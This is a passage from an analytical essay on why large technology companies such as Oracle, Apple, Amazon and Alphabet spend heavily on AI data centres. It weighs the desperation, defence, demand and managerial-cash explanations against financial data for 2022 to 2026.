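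The sums invested are also small compared with the contracts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, and Zinner describes a further $15 billion on offer under the April agreement. Even if Anthropic received the full $33 billion and spent all of it on AWS, that would cover 30 percent of the $110 billion minimum, and the rest would have to come from other sources.

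But the terms tie the investment to the purchases. Amazon releases its additional financing in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones under their commercial agreements. Google's further $20 billion depends partly on revenue targets and partly on conditions in Anthropic's computing contracts with other companies. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic, which it may collect by withholding money it owes Anthropic under some of their contracts, instead of receiving cash.

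It is also hard to say how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from outsiders. Cloud marketplaces, where companies buy Claude through Amazon or Google instead of directly, supplied 48 percent of it in the first half of 2026. A bank that buys Claude through AWS is still an outside customer. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own use and products, and that part of the revenue could be circular in the other direction. Amazon says that Fortune 500 companies are spending nearly seven times as much as a year ago on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, but gives no dollar figure.

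Anthropic's bills are about to get much larger. It has committed $895.4 billion to its suppliers, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. If its other costs stay at their third-quarter level of $7.7 billion a quarter, it will need about $100 billion over that year, while revenue at the third-quarter pace would be $68 billion.

| Anthropic's average revenue over the year to September 2027 | Revenue ($ billion) | Share of its bills covered |
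|---|---|---|
| Same as in Q3 2026 | 68 | 67% |
| 25% higher | 85 | 84% |
| 50% higher | 102 | 101% |

Anthropic grew nearly 50 percent in a single quarter, so the last row isn't far-fetched. If growth stopped completely, the $33 billion shortfall would use up a quarter of its cash and short-term investments. The later years are harder to cover. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Anthropic can end its contracts with Amazon and Google only if the supplier seriously breaches them.

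OpenAI looks weaker on this test. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites an October report in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, or about $12.5 billion a quarter. Microsoft alone received $10 billion from OpenAI in the third quarter, at least 80 percent of OpenAI's sales, and OpenAI also had to pay Amazon, its other suppliers and its staff. The comparison with Anthropic is slightly unfair, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners and OpenAI does not. Still, OpenAI almost certainly depends on investors to pay some of its computing bills, and Microsoft and Amazon are among those investors.

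Groundbreaker compares the backlog to a loan. On this view, a cloud company that builds for OpenAI has lent to a borrower that can pay only while each new group of investors values it more highly than the last. The comparison is useful, but it exaggerates the amount at risk. Amazon supplies the computing over ten years and can stop if the customer doesn't pay. It could lose what it has already spent on buildings and chips for that customer, less whatever another customer would pay to use them.

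### Why net income is a poor guide

Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that Amazon's net income fell 2.4 percent to $20.7 billion in the third quarter, although its operating income rose 61 percent. Most of the difference arose because Amazon had recorded a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on its investments in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 and had no gain of that size a year later.

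Such gains arise when an AI company sells new shares at a higher price. Accounting rules then often require existing investors to raise the value of their holdings and report the increase as profit, even though they haven't sold anything. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia together reported $69.2 billion of profit from outside their operations. The finance writer Baolian Wang, whom *Portents Of Doom* also quotes, calculates that that profit raised the earnings of the whole S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by about 12 percent.

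The same accounting rules can turn a rise in Anthropic's share price into a loss for Anthropic. Mowshowitz gives this as the reason Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026, though its business had brought in more cash than it spent. Anthropic owed investors money on notes that could be exchanged for shares, so its debt on paper grew as the shares became more valuable.

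The cloud companies can also lose money on their investments, as with Alphabet's $8.7 billion loss in the third quarter of 2026. Before generative AI, Amazon went from a net profit of $33.4 billion in 2021 to a net loss of $2.7 billion in 2022, largely because the value of its stake in Rivian, a maker of electric vans, soared and then collapsed. Net income therefore made Amazon's core business look much stronger in 2021, and much weaker in 2022, than it was.

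Operating income is a better guide because it leaves all of this out, but it still includes profit from circular revenue. If Anthropic paid AWS $5 billion in the third quarter and AWS earned its usual 39 percent margin, about $1.9 billion of Amazon's $28.1 billion operating income came from a company it partly owns.

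## Apple and Oracle: two slower-growing companies that chose differently

If weak growth drives companies to spend on AI, Apple should have been one of the biggest spenders. Its revenue rose only 6 percent in total between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025, while American consumer prices rose about 9 percent.

Apple's fiscal years end in late September. The figures through 2025 come from its annual reports, and most of the 2026 figures come from *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026).

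| Fiscal year | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth | iPhone growth | Services growth | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 394.3 | 8% | 7% | 14% | 10.7 | 2.7% |
| 2023 | 383.3 | −3% | −2% | 9% | 11.0 | 2.9% |
| 2024 | 391.0 | 2% | 0% | 13% | 9.4 | 2.4% |
| 2025 | 416.2 | 6% | 4% | 14% | 12.7 | 3.1% |
| 2026 | 478.8 | 15% | 21% | 10% (last quarter) | 9.0 | 1.9% |

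Apple's operating income grew by 11 percent between 2022 and 2025, so its core business wasn't failing. But iPhone sales, about half of its revenue, grew by only 2 percent over those three years. That is closer to Zitron's description of a big company that has run out of growth than anything in Google's or Meta's results for the same period.

Apple nevertheless spent far less on buildings and equipment than the others:

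| | Period | Capital expenditure as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Year to September 2026 | 2% |
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | about 26% |
| Alphabet | Q3 2026 | 40% |
| Microsoft | Q3 2026 | 49% |
| Meta | Q3 2026 | 54% |
| Oracle | June to August 2026 | 147% |

Alphabet spent more than five times as much in one quarter as Apple spent in the whole year, as MacDailyNews' *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026) points out.

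The third step of Zitron's argument is that investors punish a flat business, but they largely spared Apple. Its share price rose by more than 80 percent between the end of September 2022 and the end of September 2025, about as much as the S&P 500. Both started from a low point, but if investors had been punishing Apple for flat sales, its shares should have done worse than the index. Zitron could say that Apple is a different case, since his argument is mainly about Google, Meta and Microsoft, but nothing in the third step explains why investors would spare it.

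Apple kept its shareholders happy partly by buying back its own shares, which gives each remaining share a larger part of the profit. In fiscal 2023 Apple's net profit fell by 3 percent, yet earnings per share rose from $6.11 to $6.13 because there were fewer shares. A company with enough cash can therefore show investors some growth without finding a new market.

Apple's growth came back in fiscal 2026, the year it cut capital expenditure by 29 percent. Higher prices explain part of the recovery. *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the Apple commentator Jason Snell, who says the company has raised prices across the board and is still losing margin to the cost of memory chips. But many of the increases came only at the end of June, when Apple was already growing by 16 percent a year (Apple, 2026). Apple stopped publishing iPhone unit sales in 2018, so outsiders can't tell how much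 of the 21 percent rise in iPhone revenue came from price and how much from volume.

### What Apple spends on AI instead

Capital expenditure may be the wrong measure for Apple, since a company that rents computers and licenses models can spend a lot on AI without building a data centre. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Apple, Adding It Up*, looked for these costs in Apple's 2026 annual report. They found several that had risen sharply:

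- Research and development rose by $11.2 billion to $45.8 billion. Apple attributed the increase mainly to infrastructure, including AI, and to staff.
- Licensed assets, such as rights to use other companies' technology, rose by $13.5 billion to $29.6 billion.
- Commitments to buy goods and services rose by $11.5 billion to $24.8 billion. Apple will pay $5.5 billion to $6.7 billion of this each year until 2030.

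A generous estimate of Apple's AI spending is about $40 billion, or 8 percent of revenue. This counts the whole increase in research spending, all the new licensed assets, $6.7 billion of purchases and all $9.0 billion of capital expenditure. It leaves out any AI research that Apple was already paying for in 2025, but it includes a lot that isn't AI, such as content rights and factory equipment, and probably counts some costs twice. Apple's share of revenue is still less than a third of Amazon's, the next lowest in the table.

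The best known of these costs is the licence for Google's models. In June 2024 Apple promised a much more capable version of Siri, its voice assistant, then delayed it in March 2025. On 12 January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models "will be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Press reports put the licence at about $1 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors note that Apple's purchase commitments jumped by $19.9 billion in the quarter before the announcement, and that new licensed assets appeared in the quarter after it. But neither company's filings connect those sums to the agreement, and the new licences look about three times too large to be for Gemini alone.

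Google pays Apple far more for its place in Safari than Apple reportedly pays to license Gemini, a leading AI model. Google's payments, which Apple counts as services revenue, were about $20 billion in 2022. In September 2025, the court in Google's antitrust case decided not to ban them.

The agreement with Google was Apple's main change of course in 2026. Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, included the new assistant, Siri AI, in the line-up he presented with the September results (Apple, 2026). Evans reports that the cost of introducing it is one reason Apple expects a lower profit margin in the last quarter of the year. Apple is spending more on AI than before, but it chose to rent computing power and buy in a model while its sales were growing at their fastest rate since 2021.

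An earlier episode fits Zitron's theory better. In February 2024, after a year of falling revenue, Apple cancelled its ten-year project to build a car, and Bloomberg reported that many of the staff would move to generative AI. Four months later Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that it used to promote its next iPhones. This looks like a company with flat sales turning from one hoped-for market to another, although the move didn't require tens of billions of dollars of data centres.

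Zitron could still save the thesis by adding a condition, perhaps that stalled companies spend heavily on AI only if they can't raise revenue in some other way. Apple could raise it by selling more services, such as storage and subscriptions, to people who already own its devices. Evans reports that Apple has over 1.5 billion paid subscriptions, and services brought in $31.6 billion in the September quarter. But this condition would also exempt Google and Meta, which were finding ways to earn more from their existing users. Services may also stop being enough for Apple, which expects their growth to slow to 8 or 9 percent, below Zitron's double-digit threshold.

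The best explanation of how Apple could wait to spend on AI is probably that it could satisfy investors with cash. Its free cash flow was $136.1 billion in fiscal 2026, up 38 percent, and it returned $102.1 billion to shareholders, more than eleven times its capital expenditure. But a lack of cash for investors doesn't explain why Alphabet and Meta spent on AI, because they were also buying back tens of billions of dollars of shares annually before they chose to spend the money on data centres.

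### Oracle's slow decade

Oracle's revenue grew 9 percent in nine years, from $37.1 billion in fiscal 2012 to $40.5 billion in fiscal 2021, or about half the rate of inflation. Its database software is hard to replace, because a bank that keeps its records in an Oracle database would have to rewrite and test many other programs before switching. This difficulty kept existing customers but didn't bring in many new ones, while younger companies increasingly rented databases from Amazon and Microsoft.

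Oracle's fiscal years end in May. Its annual reports and Oracle (2026) give the yearly figures, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) gives capital expenditure and free cash flow for the latest quarter.

| $ billion | Revenue | Growth | Capital expenditure | Share of revenue | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 42.4 | 5% | 4.5 | 11% | 5.0 |
| 2023 | 50.0 | 18% | 8.7 | 17% | 8.5 |
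| 2024 | 53.0 | 6% | 6.9 | 13% | 11.8 |
| 2025 | 57.4 | 8% | 21.2 | 37% | −0.4 |
| 2026 | 67.4 | 17% | 55.7 | 83% | −23.7 |
| June to August 2026 | 19.3 | 30% | 28.5 | 147% | −5.4 |

The jump in fiscal 2023 came mostly from buying Cerner, a maker of hospital records software. Without Cerner, revenue would have grown by about 4 percent.

Since then, nearly all of the acceleration has come from cloud infrastructure, the business of renting out computing power. It grew by 77 percent in fiscal 2026 and by 121 percent in the quarter to August. Oracle's remaining revenue, a rough measure of its old business, grew by about 4 percent in fiscal 2026 and about 3 percent in the latest quarter, which is probably close to zero after inflation. Traditional software sales fell by 1 percent in fiscal 2026 and by 3 percent in the quarter.

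Oracle's old business is slow but not failing. Oracle attributes the software decline to customers moving to its cloud. Some of them now rent the same database as a cloud service, and if Oracle counts that revenue as cloud infrastructure, subtracting cloud infrastructure makes the old business look weaker than it is. Oracle's cloud applications, which do similar jobs to its older business software, grew by 10 percent in the latest quarter.

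### The OpenAI contract

In September 2025 Oracle announced that its backlog had risen 359 percent in a year to $455 billion, although its revenue had grown only 12 percent. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. Oracle's shares rose 36 percent in a day.

The backlog reached $664 billion by August 2026, according to Oracle (2026). That announcement doesn't name OpenAI or give its share of the total. If the original $300 billion still stands, OpenAI accounts for about 45 percent of the backlog and would owe Oracle about $60 billion a year, more than its annualised revenue of nearly $50 billion in September 2026. OpenAI also has large contracts with Microsoft and Amazon. Oracle isn't one of OpenAI's main shareholders, so this is mostly not circular revenue, but Oracle still depends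 on other investors continuing to fund OpenAI.

Oracle is already delivering computing power to OpenAI. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors in September 2026 that six of the eight buildings at its site in Abilene, Texas, were finished and that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra there, according to 华尔街见闻's *甲骨文电话会* (2026). Oracle expects about half of its total backlog to become revenue within three years.

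Oracle's newer contracts carry less risk. In some, the customer pays in advance for the AI chips or supplies them itself, and by May 2026 this hardware was worth $75 billion. Oracle says the $30 billion of AI contracts it signed in the following quarter won't require it to raise more money.

These advance payments also make Oracle's cash flow look better. Oracle reported operating cash flow of $23 billion for the quarter to August, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that $11.4 billion of it came from customers paying in advance. Without that money, free cash flow would have been about minus $17 billion instead of minus $5.4 billion.

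### Borrowing to build

Oracle can't pay for this construction from its own business. Operating cash flow covered only 57 percent of its capital expenditure in fiscal 2026. It already owed about $93 billion in May 2025, and over the next year it raised $43 billion by borrowing and $5 billion from shareholders. It then sold $20 billion of new shares in the summer of 2026.

Oracle has spent and borrowed more than it said it expected to. It planned $35 billion of capital expenditure in fiscal 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Oracle Cloud Infrastructure Surges 55% on AI Contracts*, but spent $55.7 billion. For fiscal 2027 it expects $90 billion to $95 billion, though it says customers will reduce its own share to at most $70 billion. In June 2026 Oracle said it did not expect to issue more debt that calendar year, but on 2 November it sold $10 billion of notes and $10 billion of new shares.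 Less than a week before that sale, Oracle had promised investors a cap on new fundraising through 2030, Ehsan (2026) reports in *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*.

Investors demanded good terms. The notes pay 7.0 to 8.65 percent interest, and Oracle sold the shares at 11 percent below their last closing price, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). That closing price, $130.67, was about 60 percent below their price after the jump in September 2025. If Oracle turned to AI to raise its share price, it worked only briefly.

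Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. On 9 July 2026 S&P Global Ratings cut Oracle to BBB−, its lowest *investment-grade* rating. The next step down is *junk*, which many funds are not allowed to buy. 财新网's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026) lists S&P's reasons, including rising capital expenditure, an uncertain path to profit and dependence on a few customers. The other two big agencies rate Oracle one step higher. In November Moody's kept it at Baa2, but with a negative outlook. Fitch rates it BBB with a stable outlook. 东方财富网's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026) reports that Fitch considers Oracle's finances flexible enough because the company holds more than $37 billion in cash and securities. Apple's rating is eight steps above Oracle's at both S&P and Moody's.

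Even BBB− may be too high a rating for Oracle. In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026) points out that S&P expects Oracle's debt to grow by 412 percent between fiscal 2022 and 2028 but its interest costs by only 271 percent. That would require a much lower average interest rate, which is hard to believe of a company now paying 7 to 8.65 percent. Part of the gap may come from accounting, since companies can count interest on unfinished buildings as part of the buildings' cost. S&P argues that Oracle should start collecting cash in the third to fifth years of its contracts and deserves time to prove it. But S&P also calls renting out AI computing a "no moat business", meaning that Oracle has no lasting advantage over its competitors.

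### Was Oracle desperate?

Of the six companies, Oracle best fits Zitron's description. Its old business stopped growing years before the AI boom, and it is now risking its credit rating on a new market. The slowdown clearly came before the AI spending, which is mostly not the case at Google and Meta.

From January 2025 Microsoft had a right of first refusal on new computing capacity for OpenAI, so it had probably turned down the work that Oracle won that year. Microsoft was already growing quickly without it. Oracle had more to gain from the contract and was willing to accept more risk for it.

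But a decade of slow growth alone can't explain why Oracle changed course when it did. For most of that time it behaved more like Apple, spending more than $90 billion on buying back its own shares in the four years to May 2022. It began building on this scale only when AI companies wanted more computing than the larger cloud companies were supplying. Slow growth may have made Oracle readier to take that opportunity.

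Oracle says it is investing in "unprecedented opportunities in AI Cloud Infrastructure" because demand is growing faster than supply. Its finance chief, Hilary Maxson, told investors that each project should produce a lot of cash once it is running. A desperate company would say the same, but Oracle has some evidence for its claims. Magouyrk said customers were using 97.9 percent of its AI chips and that every chip contract up for renewal in the quarter to August was renewed or resold at a 20 percent higher price, even though most of those chips were at least four years old.

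The order of events also supports Oracle's account. Nearly three-quarters of its capital expenditure since June 2024 came after it announced the $455 billion backlog, so it was mostly building for customers who had already signed rather than pushing AI into old products in the hope that someone would want it. But the signed contracts don't make the decision prudent, because one customer may account for nearly half of them and can't yet pay its bills from its own sales.

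Pressure from investors, Zitron's third step, is also a less convincing explanation at Oracle than elsewhere. Larry Ellison, its co-founder and chairman, owned about two-fifths of the shares when the building began, so other shareholders could not easily have forced him to chase growth, though he may have wanted growth anyway.

### Two companies, two choices

Apple's behaviour disproves the claim that every large technology company with stalled growth spends heavily on AI, but it doesn't rule out a tendency to do so. One example of each would be unsurprising if eight in ten stalled companies behaved like Oracle and two in ten like Apple, and equally unsurprising if the proportions were reversed.

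The two companies also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of weak growth. Oracle already rented out computers, so AI companies could become its customers, while Apple sells devices to consumers and had no cloud business to expand. Oracle also had more debt than cash, unlike Apple. Any of these differences could explain their choices just as well as their executives' fears about growth.

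## Why the companies spend: four explanations compared

Oracle and Apple both had slow-growing businesses, but only Oracle spent heavily on AI, so slow growth can't be the whole explanation. The table below shows how all six companies do on the five tests, using the latest results unless a cell gives another period.

| | Growth of old products | Volume against price | Profit before AI costs (nearest figure) | Did a slowdown come before the spending? | Capital expenditure as a share of operating cash flow |
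|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Search +12% | Clicks +8%, price +4% | Google Services +6–8%, without fines | Yes, but growth recovered before the big increase | 96% |
| Meta | +26% | Ads +10%, price +14% | Apps +8%, first half of 2026 | Yes, but growth recovered before the big increase | 89% |
| Microsoft | +11–15% without OpenAI | Office seats +5%, revenue per seat +12% | Office segment +15%, June quarter | Yes, briefly | 68% |
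| Amazon | Retail and advertising +12%, nine months | Not published | Not published | Yes, in the cloud, but growth recovered before the big increase | 125% |
| Apple | iPhone +21%, after 2% in three years | Not published | Operating income +11%, 2022 to 2025 | Yes, but no heavy spending followed | 6% |
| Oracle | All but cloud infrastructure +3% | Not published | Not published | Yes, by about a decade | 174% |

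None of the six has a failing core business. Oracle's is slow, and the other five are growing by more than 10 percent a year, though Apple reached that pace only recently. Microsoft and Meta now get more of their growth from price than from volume, while Google gets more from volume. The companies differ most in the last column.

### Did the slower growers spend more?

If slow growth drives AI spending, the companies that grew most slowly before 2023 should have spent the largest share of their revenue on it afterwards. The growth figures below come from annual reports and cover search advertising for Alphabet and total revenue for the other companies. The figures for Microsoft, Apple and Oracle are for fiscal years.

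| | Yearly growth, 2019 to 2022 | Growth in 2022 | Latest capital expenditure as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 22% | 9% | 26% |
| Alphabet | 18% | 9% | 40% |
| Meta | 18% | −1% | 54% |
| Microsoft | 16% | 18% | 49% |
| Apple | 15% | 8% | 2% |
| Oracle | 2% | 5% | 147% |

The slower-growing companies did spend somewhat more. The rank correlation between slow growth and spending, which can run from −1 (opposite orderings) to +1 (identical orderings), is about 0.4 with either measure of growth. Six companies in random order would produce a correlation at least that high more than a fifth of the time, so this is weak support for Zitron. Without Apple, the correlation rises to 0.9 on the three-year figures, but Apple is the company that contradicts him, so excluding it would bias the comparison in his favor.

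The result also depends on measuring spending as a share of revenue. Amazon's share looks low partly because its retail business has enormous sales and thin margins. If we rank the companies by the share of operating cash flow they spend, the correlation with earlier growth is close to zero.

### Desperation

Zitron argues that the companies spend because they have no other big market to move into. In his 2024 essay, he called each of the industry's odd new products "an act of desperation" to keep growth going. By July 2026, he focused more on why the companies can't stop. He argues that nobody judges the results while the companies are still building, but that once they stop, investors will ask why they spent the money and what their next big thing is. He thinks they have no answer. In *The AI Compute Demand Story Is A Lie*, he attributes even the shortage of computing capacity to "the desperation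 of hyperscalers" and the AI laboratories' greed, not to strong demand.

If Zitron is right, spending should follow a slowdown and ease when growth returns. But Jander (2026), in *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising*, calculates that capital expenditure at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft grew by 60 percent in 2025, while their revenue grew by an average of 16.5 percent.

Zitron also assumes that companies in trouble take bigger risks. Research on this is mixed. In 1980 the management scholar Edward Bowman compared companies within 85 industries and found that in most of them, the less profitable companies had more erratic profits. One reading is that troubled companies take bigger risks. In 1988 Avi Fiegenbaum and Howard Thomas found the same pattern among companies that earned less than was typical for their industry, and the reverse among those that earned more. That fits the finding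 in psychology that people who are losing will gamble to get back to even.

However, one terrible year lowers a company's average profit and makes its profits more erratic, so arithmetic may explain some of the pattern. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued in 1981 that threatened organisations often become rigid instead. They centralise control, cut costs and fall back on what they know. Meta did much the same in late 2022, when it laid off staff and cancelled data centres. It raised its spending again only once it had recovered.

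### Defence of a business that AI could replace

A company can be growing well and still fear that a new technology will take its customers. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) describes a pattern that the business scholar Clayton Christensen first found among makers of disk drives. The leading companies were good at making improvements their existing customers wanted, such as more storage. They did badly when someone introduced a drive that stored less but was smaller, lighter and tougher. Their best customers had no use for it and the margins were low, so the leading companies left it to newcomers.

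Early chatbots fit this description fairly well. They made up facts and had no links, so they were poor search engines, but they were convenient. Christensen's original theory therefore implies that Google would spend too little on chatbots, but it did not.

In a 2005 study of how newspapers responded to the internet, Clark Gilbert found that managers gave it more money when they saw it as a threat than when they saw it as an opportunity. The money often failed to help because the newspapers couldn't change how they worked. Christensen and colleagues add that established companies tend to "cram" a new technology into the market they already serve. Microsoft put Copilot into Office, and Google put AI answers above its search results. Zitron takes such moves as a sign of desperation, but companies defending a healthy product make them too.

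The economist Kenneth Arrow gave an older reason for established companies to hold back. In *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), he compared an invention's value to a monopolist with its value to an inventor selling to a competitive industry. If the invention is a big enough improvement, the inventor collects the whole new profit, but the monopolist gains only the new profit minus the old one, because the invention replaces its existing business.

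Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent anything in its market. Without that assumption, the result can reverse. Suppose Pantry, the fictional recipe website, now makes $10 million a year, and an AI cook would replace its recipe pages and make $12 million.

| Yearly profit, $ million | With an AI cook | Without one | Gain from building it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry, if nobody else can build one | 12 | 10 | 2 |
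| A newcomer with the market to itself | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Pantry, if a rival will build one otherwise | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| That rival, competing with Pantry | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Pantry would have little reason to spend if it were protected from competition, but it should be willing to outspend a rival that threatened it. Two competing companies earn less together ($8 million) than one company earns on its own ($12 million), so Pantry has more to lose than the rival has to gain. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents and concluded that a monopolist might outspend even a rival that was better at research.

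Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that Gilbert and Newbery had assumed nobody could sell a patent afterwards. If companies can trade, the more efficient inventor wins the race and the two companies can then make a deal. Apple's licence for Google's models and Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI both look like deals of that kind.

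Fear of losing profits from existing products can slow a company's innovation even when newcomers threaten it. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) uses a statistical model to study competition among disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998. The established companies had lower costs than the newcomers and strong reasons to move first, but they were slower to innovate. Reluctance to compete with their own products explained at least 51 percent of the delay.

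Google held back less. Its managers declared a "code red" three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and they later launched AI Mode even though it earns less per query than ordinary search. That fits a company trying to keep its customers from switching to a rival. Defence is a much weaker explanation for spending by Amazon's cloud business or Oracle. Christensen and colleagues stress that the same innovation can threaten one company and help another. The internet hurt shops but helped catalogue retailers, who were already set up to sell at a distance. AI could likewise replace a search engine while bringing business to cloud providers, because the companies building it need to rent computers.

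### Demand for more computing than they can supply

The companies say they spend because customers want more computing than they can supply. The newsletter *Same Capex, Different Denominators* reports that Amazon says it pays for land, power, buildings and hardware 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers. So if demand is growing fast, a cloud company will, for years, spend far more on AI than it earns from it, even if every project is a good investment.

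If this explanation is right, the heaviest spenders should be the companies that rent out computers, and they should mostly build after customers have signed. The growth of their older products shouldn't affect their spending. The explanation fits Oracle well, since most of its construction followed its huge contracts and customers renewed leases on old chips at higher prices. It also fits Apple, which has no cloud business and spent little. Meta is the exception, because it spends over half its revenue on capital expenditure, mainly for its own use. Its executives can argue that better advertising will pay for the computers, but it has no backlog of cloud contracts to cover the cost.

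Zitron objects that so much of the demand comes from two AI companies. He cites an estimate by Barclays analyst Ross Sandler that OpenAI and Anthropic will supply 73 percent of Amazon's AI revenue in 2026. Stephen Ju of UBS puts the share at 59 percent. Either figure would make the spending riskier. But a company that builds to fill orders from one or two large customers is still responding to demand, so the concentration is better evidence about whether Amazon's spending is wise than about why Amazon is doing it.

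### Managers with cash to spend

A company's managers and its owners can want different things. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers tend to make companies bigger than they should be, because a bigger company gives them more power, usually more pay, and more senior jobs to hand out as promotions. The problem is worst in companies with a lot of *free cash flow*, which Jensen defined more narrowly than accountants do, as the cash left after a company has paid for every project worth more than it costs. Owners want that money back, but managers prefer to keep it, partly because they can then start projects without asking investors for funds.

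His main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold during the 1970s, which made the oil companies very rich just as demand for oil was starting to fall. They kept drilling, and in 1982–84 each dollar that 30 large companies spent on exploration and development produced an estimated value ranging from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. The companies also bought businesses they knew little about, as when Mobil bought a retailer and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment. From 1975 to 1981, an oil company's shares tended to fall when it announced more exploration, whereas an industrial company's shares tended to rise when it announced more investment.

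Under Jensen's explanation, managers can waste money without being afraid of anything. An oil company, for example, could make record profits and waste them in the same year. This explanation fits Meta's long and costly commitment to the metaverse better than desperation does, since Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and kept spending in good years and bad. Google and Meta also had plenty of cash in 2023 and 2024, when they began to build faster.

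The explanation that companies spend on AI because they have spare cash fits Apple and Oracle badly. Apple had more spare cash than almost any other company and gave most of it back to shareholders, while Oracle had little and borrowed heavily to build. Big technology companies also pay their executives largely in shares, so a project that investors dislike costs them money.

The explanation has also become weaker for the other companies because they are no longer spending only spare cash. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* describes a shift from cash to debt, and Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle have all recently spent more than their operations bring in. Jensen thought that debt could discipline managers, but he mainly meant borrowing to pay shareholders, which leaves managers with less to spend, whereas borrowing to build data centres gives them more.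 The main safeguard is that lenders and new shareholders can examine the plans first and refuse to fund them, or demand better terms, as they did with Oracle.

### What executives say about their motives

In public, executives mostly stress the danger of spending too little. The essay *AI Capex Arms Race* quotes Pichai telling investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". In September 2025, Zuckerberg accepted that AI might be a bubble and that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but said he thought moving too slowly was the greater risk.

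These statements are weak evidence because they fit all four explanations. Pichai could have said the same thing if he feared ChatGPT, saw a huge new market, had run out of other ideas, or liked running a bigger company. He and Zuckerberg were also justifying how they spend shareholders' money, and a chief executive is unlikely to tell investors that the company is desperate.

Pichai could call overspending the smaller risk because Google's search business would cover the loss. Anthropic has no older business to fall back on. *AI Capex Arms Race* also quotes its head, Dario Amodei, who said in February 2026 that buying computing for a trillion dollars of revenue could bankrupt the company if only $800 billion came in.

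Private documents are better evidence, but few have been released. In June 2019 Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training AI models. The email came out in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI the following month, while its revenue was growing quickly. Scott was worried about a rival rather than sales, which supports defence as the motive for that billion-dollar deal but doesn't explain why Microsoft now spends more than $40 billion a quarter.

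### Where the explanations overlap

Much of what the companies did fits several explanations, so it helps to look for events that count against at least one of them.

| What happened | Desperation | Defence | Demand | Cash-rich managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google raised the alarm within weeks of ChatGPT's launch | Possible | Fits well | Possible | Poor fit |
| Alphabet, Meta and Amazon spent most after growth recovered | Poor fit | Possible | Fits well | Fits well |
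| Apple had slow growth and plenty of cash, but spent little | Poor fit | Possible | Fits well | Poor fit |
| Oracle had slow growth and little cash, but spent the most | Fits well | Poor fit | Fits well | Poor fit |
| Meta spent heavily without a large cloud business | Possible | Possible | Poor fit | Fits well |

No single explanation fits all five rows. Demand comes closest, but it doesn't account for Meta.

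Defence and desperation are especially easy to confuse, because in both cases frightened executives hurry out unfinished products and talk about the danger of falling behind. Executives at a desperate company are frightened because an old product has already stopped growing, while those at a defensive company fear that a rival might replace a product that still sells well. Google was briefly in both positions in early 2023, with search revenue almost flat and ChatGPT spreading quickly, so we can't tell from the "code red" alone which fear mattered more.

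Growth from AI is ambiguous too. If Microsoft grows by 19 percent and AI supplies half of that, a supporter of Zitron can say that AI rescued a business growing by less than 10 percent, while a critic can use the same numbers to say that a healthy company added a successful product. To choose between these interpretations, we would need to know what Microsoft would otherwise have done with the money and staff, and whether its AI products replaced sales of its older ones.

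### What Zitron's claim would have to rule out

The claim is testable only if some result would count against it. Luu complains that most of Zitron's later predictions are either impossible to falsify or not yet due. Zitron has also made conflicting statements about the core businesses. In late July 2026, he argued that AI couldn't be behind the companies' growth, because that would mean their existing businesses had basically stopped growing in 2022, "which is most assuredly not the case". Soon afterwards, he wrote that without OpenAI and Anthropic the three big cloud companies' underlying businesses were clearly "deteriorating". Because he has said both, neither strong nor weak growth could prove him wrong.

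Testing Zitron's claim requires a definition of the old business, a growth rate and a date. His phrase about double-digit growth suggests that a company's revenue should have grown by less than 10 percent a year in the two years before its spending took off. Take-off here means the first year from 2023 onward in which capital expenditure rose by more than half.

| | Take-off year | Yearly growth in the two years before | Under 10%? |
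|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (search) | 2024 | 8% | Yes |
| Amazon | 2024 | 11% | No, narrowly |
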